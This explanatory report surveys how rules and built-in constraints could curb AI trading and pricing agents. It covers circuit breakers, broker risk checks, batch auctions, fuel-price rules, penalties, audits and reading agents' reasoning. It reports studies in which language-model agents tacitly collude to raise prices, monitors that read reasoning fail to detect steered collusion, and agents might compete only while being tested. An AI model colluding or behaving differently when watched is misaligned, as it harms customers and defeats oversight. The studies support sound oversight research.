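A tax on trades would do little to stop a crash. An agent that expects a price to fall another 3% will still pay 0.1% to sell, and the tax will have driven away some of the fast traders who might have bought from it. Sweden taxed share trades from 1984 and doubled the rate in 1986. Steven Umlauf found that much of the trading in the most active Swedish shares moved to London, and that volatility did not fall. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann studied a French tax introduced in 2012 and found that it reduced trading and liquidity without improving the market in other ways.

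A narrower charge could apply only to the behaviour that causes trouble. Since 2013 Italy has taxed fast traders on orders they cancel or change within half a second, once these exceed a set share of their orders. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, suggest that trading venues consider fees that rise with a trader's cancellations, but their evidence for this is weak. They trained agents on past prices of three cryptocurrencies and rewarded one kind for rapid buying and selling, as a stand-in for a manipulator. That kind had the fewest periods of heavy losses, but they lasted the longest. The agents could not place orders and cancel them, affect the price or interact with each other, so the experiment measured only their own losses.

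### Trading halts

American share markets have two kinds of automatic halt. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, all trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Regulators added the second kind, price bands for individual shares, after the 2010 flash crash. A large company's shares usually cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

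*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a market crash to a bank run. Each investor sells because others are selling, even if everyone would be better off waiting. A halt interrupts the run and gives buyers time to arrive, as the five-second pause in E-Mini trading did in 2010.

The prospect of a trading halt can also start the rush to sell that the halt is supposed to prevent. Suppose a fund has borrowed heavily and the market is down 4%. If trading stops at 5%, the fund will be stuck with its shares while its lender worries about the loan. So it sells now, which pushes the market closer to 5%, and other funds do the same. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) calls this the magnet effect. In their model, volatility rises sharply as the market nears the limit, which makes a halt more likely, and their data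 support the prediction. AI agents that watch the same limit could make the rush faster and more uniform.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day when it fell 7%. On January 4, the rule's first day, the market fell 5%, reopened after the halt and reached the 7% limit within minutes. On January 7, the trading session lasted less than half an hour. According to MIT Sloan, the 5% halt was in use for four days and was triggered on two of them before China abolished it. Wang, Kim and colleagues conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed prices from reflecting new information.

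China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, so investors who missed the first chance to sell had good reason to hurry. The first two American limits, 7% and 13%, are six points apart. In March 2020 the market hit the first on four days but never reached the second. This suggests that spacing matters, though the two markets differed in many other ways.

Halts also work only if someone can stop the market, which is why Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, doubts their value in private or fragmented markets. Cryptocurrency markets already have this problem, because a halt on one exchange would leave agents free to sell on another. Aldridge and colleagues note that crypto venues largely lack halts for single assets. All three currencies in their data had their worst hour at the same time, on October 10, 2025, when one lost more than a quarter of its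 value.

Some researchers propose ways to slow markets of AI agents without immediately halting them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a series of measures that begins with higher transaction costs or slower access for the most active agents and ends with a general pause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its action in the market. A delay gives people more time to respond, but it also slows agents that would buy while prices are falling.

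### Limits that firms have to set

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers that send orders to exchanges for themselves or for clients. The broker must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) points out that the broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. A broker therefore cannot rely solely on checks run by the developer of a client's agent.

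The SEC adopted this rule in 2010, but requiring firms to have reasonable controls does not guarantee that the controls work. Knight Capital's trading disaster came two years later, and Knight became the first firm the SEC punished for breaking the rule.

RTS 6, the EU's equivalent for investment firms, is more specific. A firm must test each trading algorithm before using it and cap the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. It must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds, and have a *kill function* that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. Once a year, it must check that its systems can handle twice the busiest traffic of the previous six months. Both the American and EU rules also require detailed records and surveillance for manipulation, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026).

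These limits work best against errors that would also hurt the firm. The program that sold $4.1 billion of futures in 2010 was hedging shares its owner held, so it could have passed a check on credit and size. The danger came from a lack of buyers, which a credit limit does not measure. RTS 6 requires firms not to contribute to disorderly markets, but each firm can test only its own algorithms. A kill function can make things worse, because it cancels the firm's buy orders as well as its sell orders.

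*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) argues that current rules do not adequately cover systems that change their own strategies. A test from last month may no longer describe what such an agent does, but a cap on order size still works because it is imposed from outside the agent. Adrian adds that generative AI lets firms move a strategy from design to market more quickly, which will tend to leave less time for tests.

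### Auctions instead of races

Most exchanges trade continuously, so the first order to arrive wins. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed *batch auctions*, which collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and fill them at a single price.

Suppose a market maker offers a share at 100 and news raises its value to 101. In continuous trading, the fastest agent buys at 100 and gains 1, so being a microsecond faster is worth paying for. In a batch auction, every agent that reacts before the interval ends can bid, and competition pushes the price toward 101. A one-microsecond advantage matters only if the news arrives at the last moment. With an interval of a tenth of a second, that would happen about once in 100,000 times.

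Batch auctions could also reduce the reward for selling first in a crash. In the earlier example with four agents, the first to sell gets the best price. If all four sell in the same batch, they get the same price, so a deployer gains less by setting its trigger slightly tighter than everyone else's. But the total price drop would still be large, and agents whose triggers go off minutes apart would sell in different batches.

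Filling orders in batches is practical. Taiwan's stock exchange did it every few seconds until 2020. The main obstacle is that exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, so an exchange that ended the race for speed would lose some of that income.

### One price rise a day

Austrian petrol stations can cut their prices at any time but can raise them only at noon. According to VOL.AT's *Austria Extends Fuel Price Regulation Until 2028*, Austria first restricted increases to the start of the business day in 2009, then changed the time to noon in 2011. Drivers learn to fill up in the morning, and stations cannot keep raising and lowering prices all day.

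However, the rule may discourage price cuts. Software can still punish a cut by matching it immediately, and the punishment lasts longer because neither station can raise its price again until the next noon. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre. At 1 p.m. one cuts its price by 2 cents and takes all the customers, gaining €1 before its rival's software matches the cut ten minutes later. If both could return to the old price at 2 p.m., the first station would lose €1.67 after the match. Under the noon rule, neither can raise its price until noon the next day, and the first station loses about €46.

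PYMNTS's *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (2026) reports that some studies of Austria found benefits for drivers, others found higher margins, and a recent one found no significant effect on prices.

Germany adopted a similar rule on April 1, 2026, after the Iran war pushed up fuel prices. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after. Prices went from seven or eight cycles a day to one. Margins on petrol rose by about 6 cents a litre. Diesel margins rose by 2 to 3 cents, too little to rule out chance.

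Every station came under the rule on the same day, so there was no comparison group, and wholesale prices were unusually unstable. The effect also weakened over time. If the rule had made collusion easier, diesel margins should have risen too, although a global diesel shortage may have hidden the change. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* reached similar results with another method, finding that petrol prices rose by nearly 5 cents and that there was no discernible effect on diesel.

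Even a simple rule needs enforcement. dpa's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026) reports that a consumer service found violations at 2,995 of 15,240 stations. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* says the government's first review found that prices were steadier but probably not lower. By September, the upper house of parliament was considering whether to scrap the rule, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026).

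A stricter rule would fix every petrol station's price for a full day, so a rival could not match a cut until the next morning. Western Australia has required this since 2001. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found in *Learning to Coordinate* (2019) that BP nevertheless led its rivals into weekly price jumps, which raised margins. People ran that scheme, but software that learns could presumably find it too.

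Jung and colleagues explain that Austria publishes only the prices of the cheaper half of stations, so a station has to be relatively cheap to appear at all. Germany left this restriction out of its rule.

### Marketplaces that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can reward sellers who cut prices by showing them to more customers. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest tested such rules in theory and on simulated sellers that used Q-learning. The rules could lower prices even when sellers were patient enough to collude, but in the simulations the marketplace might have to consider sellers' past behaviour and favour some over others to achieve this.

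The Q = 100 − P market shows why past behaviour matters. Suppose the marketplace displays only the first seller to cut its price, and replaces it only if a rival undercuts it by at least 10. A seller that goes from 60 to 59 now earns 1,599 a round instead of 800. A rival that matches 59 sells nothing, and the first seller keeps earning 1,599. To retaliate, the rival has to charge 49 or less. Small price cuts that cost the rival little profit no longer work as punishment, so an agreement to charge 60 is harder to sustain.

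The marketplace's operator may not want prices to fall all the way, though. If it takes a percentage of sales, it earns most at a price of 50, where P × (100 − P) is largest. It would gain by breaking up a cartel that charges 60 but lose if competition then pushed the price to 20. A fixed fee per sale would suit customers better, because the operator would earn more with every extra unit sold.

When products differ, hiding sellers also harms customers who would have preferred a hidden seller's product. Real marketplaces favour cheap offers to some extent, but nobody has field-tested the full design against learning agents. The design also doesn't apply to shops that sell through their own websites.

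### Kill switches and registers

In June 2026 Breeden asked, as a research question, whether markets need a switch that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England has not proposed a rule. A switch that stopped only AI agents would also remove their buy orders, which could deepen a fall in prices. The authorities would also need to know which orders came from AI agents. EU and British firms already report a code for the algorithm behind a trade, but the code does not show whether the algorithm learns or which model it uses.

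In the United States, the CFTC took up the problem of identification at a public forum on October 28, 2026. The forum opened a series that the CFTC (2026) had described as roundtables on new financial technologies. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026), one of the forum's two sessions dealt with agents, and the agenda included no proposal for a new rule.

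CFTC chairman Michael Selig used the example of a refrigerator that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that Selig asked whether the developer would have to register, who would answer for the agent's actions, and how a regulator could find the customer behind its trades. Existing rules assume regulators can identify every participant and its role. Selig also warned that agents built on similar models might trade alike, but said agents could give small traders better tools for managing risk. The forum resulted in a promise of a "grounded" approach and a request for industry comments, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

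In 2015 the agency proposed stricter rules that would have required some automated traders to register and give officials access to their source code. It dropped the plan in 2020 after strong opposition from the industry.

Chiodo and Müller go much further and propose registers of algorithms in many sectors, licences to deploy them and duties to monitor them. They argue that the number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of systems. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. But the number of pairs is a poor guide to danger. The two booksellers' programs were enough to send a price out of control, and fifty agents that reason alike may be more dangerous than a hundred that reason differently.

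An authority could still use a register to check whether two petrol stations use the same vendor's software, or to identify which trading firms to question after a crash. The register would not lower prices by itself, and small deployers that run an agent from a laptop would be hard to find.

### Harms that no rule reaches

Current rules mostly apply to visible events, such as a huge order, a sharp fall in prices or a message between competitors. In most consumer markets, no rule applies when separate agents learn to keep prices high without an agreement. The noon rule limits when sellers can raise prices, but not by how much.

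No trading rule requires an agent to use everything it knows. The agents that Dou and colleagues simulated could hold back their orders without breaching any order limit or triggering a halt. No rule limits how many competing deployers use the same model, either. British and EU rules on critical suppliers address outages and cyberattacks, but a shared model can lead a hundred agents to sell even when it is working properly.

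Few rules cover the overuse of shared resources either. New York's ban on reselling restaurant bookings does not stop an agent from overbooking for its own user. A restaurant can solve that problem itself by taking a deposit, but a charity that runs a free website cannot charge crawlers that hide who they are.

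## Constraints built into the agents

When separate agents learn to keep prices high, the law and market rules usually do not stop them, but their developers or deployers could. The mildest constraint is a sentence in the prompt that forbids collusion. A developer could also train the model not to collude, or a deployer could change the goal it gives the agent. Ordinary software can block certain actions whatever the model decides. The strongest constraint is an outside authority that sets rules the agents can read and fines those that break them.

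### A sentence in the prompt

Instructions against collusion have had very different results. Keppo and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, and prices fell from far above the competitive level to just above cost. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.1 agents the profit prompt from Fish and colleagues' experiments and added a warning that a regulator was monitoring the market. The warning removed more than half of the excess price.

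In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), however, agents running on a small version of DeepSeek-R1 raised their prices when told to avoid collusion. They also earned less, so the instruction hurt both customers and firms. The researchers think the extra text made the small model reason less well, and found that such prompts worked better with GPT-5.4. All three experiments used two sellers in the same simulated market:

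| Model | Runs | Price without the instruction | Price with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 57% above competitive | 29% below |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7 | 17% above | 7% above |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 20 | 13% above | 29% above |

A longer prohibition did little in a market where firms choose quantities. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two firms sold two products, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply. The prohibition banned dividing the market but also required each firm to maximise its own profit, which is easy to do by specialising in the product it makes more cheaply. On a scale from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), the average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast agents. It rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini agents, although the same model had priced near cost when Keppo and colleagues told it not to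 collude.

A deployer therefore cannot assume that an instruction that worked for one model or market will work in another. The deployer may not want it to work, either. Keppo and colleagues found that the instruction cut the margin on each sale in their market from about $1.31 to 4 cents, far below the 47 cents that sellers would earn at the competitive price. They accept that firms have little incentive to add such text and that outsiders would struggle to check it. Firms that tune their prompts for profit may also encourage collusion without intending to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that automatically improved prompts led agents to stable tacit collusion, even in markets they had not seen before.

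### Changing the model itself

Training could be harder to undo than a prompt, but there is little direct evidence that training against collusion works. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during the training of their small models, the agents learned to wage them, but mostly in the situations where the researchers had forced them. An agent trained to compete in one simulated market may likewise collude in another.

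*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) proposes training trading agents on the regulatory rule book, using a method Anthropic published in 2022 in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles and learns from the corrections. Regulators or exchanges could require firms to include their rules in the training, and managers would have to keep reinforcing the rules so that the agent did not forget them. The paper also proposes testing agents alongside other agents in a simulated market, to look for conditions in which they make a shock worse. But an agent that obeys the rule book can still do lawful harm, for example by holding back its orders, as Dou and colleagues' agents did.

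The most promising result comes from adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* restarted ten finished runs from each round and simulated ten continuations each time to find which decisions most raised or lowered later profits. It then calculated the difference between the model's internal activity in the 50 decisions that most favoured collusion and in the 50 that most favoured competition. Subtracting a multiple of this difference while the model wrote its reasoning lowered the average price to 1.494, against a competitive price of 1.473.

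The adjustment also worked with three sellers and at other price levels, as did the same method on larger models from another family. Its effect was weaker when only some of the sellers used it. Adding the difference instead of subtracting it produced the strongest collusion in the study, with sellers earning 78% of the extra profit a cartel would earn. A developer can make such a change in either direction, but a shop that rents the model over the internet usually could not make or detect it.

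### A weight on customers' surplus

A deployer could also tell its agent to care about customers. Suppose a single seller has the Q = 100 − P market to itself, and its agent maximises profit plus a weight *w* times customers' surplus:

(P − 20)(100 − P) + *w*(100 − P)²/2.

Raising the price slightly changes profit at a rate of 120 − 2P and costs customers 100 − P. The agent stops raising the price when 120 − 2P = *w*(100 − P), which gives

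P = (120 − 100*w*)/(2 − *w*).

| Weight *w* | Price | Profit | Customers' surplus | Lost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 57.89 | 1,596 | 886 | 718 |
| 0.5 | 46.67 | 1,422 | 1,422 | 356 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |

A small weight costs the firm little because profit is nearly flat around its highest point. At a weight of 0.1, the firm loses about 4 in profit and customers gain 86. At 0.5, customers gain 622 but the firm loses 178, so no firm would adopt that weight on its own.

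The agent also has to estimate customers' surplus, because it sees only sales. Its deployer might use a simpler stand-in, such as a bonus for every unit sold. In this market, a bonus of 26.67 per unit would also lead the agent to charge 46.67. But if the agent could choose pack sizes, it could earn the bonus twice by selling half-size packs, without helping anyone. Hall warns more generally that an agent will pursue whatever its reward measures, so a stand-in that matches the real aim at first may not continue to do so.

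Breeden suggested using simulations to explore whether trading agents' goals could include public policy objectives. A trading agent would find it hard to estimate its effect on others. Suppose four agents will sell after the price falls 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% from 100, and each sale lowers the price by one point. Bad news takes the price to 98. The first agent sells, which triggers the other three in turn, and the price falls to 94. If the first agent had waited, the price would have stayed at 98, so its sale lowered the price for other sellers by 4 points. If the other three agents sold only after a 10% fall, the same sale would have lowered the price by just 1 point. The first agent sees a price of 98 in both cases, so it cannot tell how much harm it is about to do. A regulator that could see every firm's selling thresholds would be better able to judge the harm.

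### Hard limits on what the agent may do

Ordinary software can reject an agent's decision without relying on the model's judgement. In the Q = 100 − P market, a maximum price of 30 would leave customers a surplus of at least 2,450. However, if unit costs rose to 35, the seller would have to stop selling or wait for someone to change the limit. A limit that rises with costs avoids this but gives the firm less reason to keep costs down. A shared maximum can also help sellers collude by giving them an obvious price to settle on. Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango (2003) found signs of this among American credit-card issuers in the 1980s, whose interest rates clustered at legal ceilings.

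For trading agents, Hall recommends closely monitored risk limits, a kill switch and stop-loss limits, which make an agent sell or stop trading once its losses reach a set amount. These protect the deployer, but Hall notes that similar stop-loss rules can make many firms sell at once. The four agents that sold from 98 down to 94 were following stop-loss limits. A cap on how fast an agent may sell would protect other investors better, but it would leave the deployer exposed to losses for longer.

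### Penalties that agents can read

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested rules backed by penalties. Software checked the public results of each round for signs of market division, mainly a firm concentrating on one product or a product that one firm dominated. A firm first received a warning. If the division continued, the firm paid fines of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, and could eventually be suspended. Two consecutive rounds without violations could reduce its penalty. Before every decision, each agent could read its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

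The researchers ran 90 markets under each set of rules, divided equally among three models and the three possible pairs of them:

| Rules | Average collusion score (0–4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44% |
| Readable rules with penalties | 1.82 | 6% |

The penalties lowered the score in all six line-ups, partly through the 427 fines imposed across the 90 runs. A selfish agent has reason to stop when the expected penalty is larger than the extra profit. In the earlier two-product example, dividing the market raises a firm's profit from 1,300 to 1,600, so if the software detects it half the time, the penalty has to be more than 600.

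The collusion score is weak evidence that customers benefited. It measures specialisation and concentration, which the agents were also fined for, and the study did not report what customers gained. The researchers acknowledge that the agents could also have learned to stay just inside the limits. For example, a firm had to bring a concentration index down to 0.65 to qualify for relief. In a market with two firms, one of them can do this while keeping 77% of a product's sales.

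Garra tested a penalty whose rules the agents could not read. Each round, software calculated how far a firm's price exceeded the competitive price, added part of this excess to a running total, and deducted a share of that total from the firm's profit. The share grew with the recent average price. The agents saw only their reduced profits. With the profit prompt, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.51, close to the competitive 1.47, so readable rules may not be essential if agents have 300 rounds to learn. Each version had only seven runs.

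Garra's formula shows why the penalty worked. If both firms stay at the monopoly price of 1.92, each earns about 34 a round before the penalty but only 17 after it, less than the 22 it would earn under competition. But two agents could get around the penalty by both charging about 1.56, where the deduction is still tiny and each could keep nearly 26 a round.

Small penalties may not be enough. In the experiments with the small DeepSeek-R1 model, another copy of the model set fines of a few percent of profit, and the average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64. The other two studies found larger effects, probably in large part because their rules made sustained collusion expensive, although the models and markets also differed. A real authority would need legal power to impose such penalties. An online marketplace could more easily write them into its contracts with sellers.

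### Testing the price record for regret

An authority also needs a way to check that a constraint works. One option is a *regret* test, which checks for profit that the seller passed up, like the swap-regret check described earlier. Suppose both sellers in the Q = 100 − P market charge 60 and earn 800 each. One agent occasionally tries 59 and earns 1,599. Its record shows that it passed up about 800 in each round at 60, so the agent fails the test. The test ignores any retaliation that might have followed a price cut, so it can catch sellers who keep prices high out of fear of retaliation.

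In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline, Long and Zhang turned this idea into an audit. With high probability, the audit passes a seller whose regret is below a set threshold and fails one whose regret is at least twice that threshold. Nobody can observe what an untried price would have earned, so the agent has to try alternatives and record how likely it was to choose each price. The researchers prove that a seller can add these steps to any low-regret algorithm at a small cost. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) removes the requirement that the agent give every possible price some chance of being chosen.

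Language-model agents that only name a price do not record such probabilities. Bichler and colleagues' cheaper design, in which the model assigns probabilities to prices, would suit the audit better.

The audit is much weaker if the authority does not know the seller's costs. If a seller charging 60 could plausibly claim that a unit costs it 59, cutting the price to 59 would appear to earn it nothing, and the audit would find no regret. The 2025 study's experiments confirm that an authority with very limited knowledge of costs may miss prices above the competitive level.

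### Reading the agent's reasoning

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before choosing a price, which seems to give supervisors an easier way to check them. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared this reasoning with the agents' pricing for nine models in markets with two sellers and eight of those models in markets with three. They checked whether the influences an agent described, such as its rival's price, predicted the agent's own prices, and whether it priced as cooperatively or competitively as it said it would.

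Agents that reasoned accurately often colluded. With two sellers, GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what influenced its prices, yet captured 56% of the extra profit available to a cartel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 98%. Its account was less accurate, but it priced as cooperatively as it said it would. Across the nine models, collusion had no significant link to the accuracy of the reasoning.

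Reading an agent's reasoning has some value as a check, since someone who read Sonnet's could have noticed the cooperation. But the experiment that adjusted a model's internal activity gives a stronger reason not to rely on this check. In that experiment, seven language models judged the agents' reasoning, and none could reliably tell agents steered toward competition from those steered toward collusion. Lee and Park conclude that authorities should mainly audit prices. They also suggest testing how an agent responds to hypothetical moves by rivals, much as Tran and Yu's audit does.

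*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that reasoning agents pass collusion tests before they set real prices. Testers would keep the tests secret, change them often and use a variety of rivals. They would check prices as well as profits, because agents that price above the monopoly level can harm customers while earning little. Changing an agent's prompt or model would void its certificate.

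An agent might still recognise a test and compete only while being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. Hall raises the same problem for trading agents and wants tests to establish whether an agent values compliance or only avoids getting caught.

### Who would accept the constraint

A seller whose agent restrains its prices can gain customers. Suppose two sellers charge 60 and earn 800 each, and one gives its agent a weight of 0.5 on customers' surplus. The agent cuts its price to 46.67, wins every customer and earns 1,422 until its rival responds. If the rival matches the new price, each seller earns 711, which is 89 less than before, because the price is lower.

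Sellers therefore have no reason to ask for a rule that constrains all of them, but trading firms might. In the earlier example of a chain of sales, an agent that waits may sell at 95 instead of 98, but if every agent waits, the price never falls that far. Similarly, all users of a shared resource can gain if everyone takes less. Competition law may limit what rival firms can agree to, however. Where only customers benefit, pressure for restraint has to come from the law, a marketplace or a developer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supply most of the market for AI agents, so restraint built into their models would affect many deployers at once, though some would then have a reason to switch to a less restrained model.

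An authority may not need to constrain every seller. Garra added a third seller that set random prices near the old competitive level, and the other two sellers' average price fell to 1.33, below the new competitive price of 1.39. Some of that drop came from ordinary competition with an extra seller. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single no-regret learner broke up algorithmic collusion, although a rival using a fixed mix of prices can keep prices high against some such learners.

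Timing may matter too. *Sticky Collusion* points out that these earlier remedies acted while collusion was forming. A shop that constrains its agent only after prices have been high for months cannot count on the same effect.
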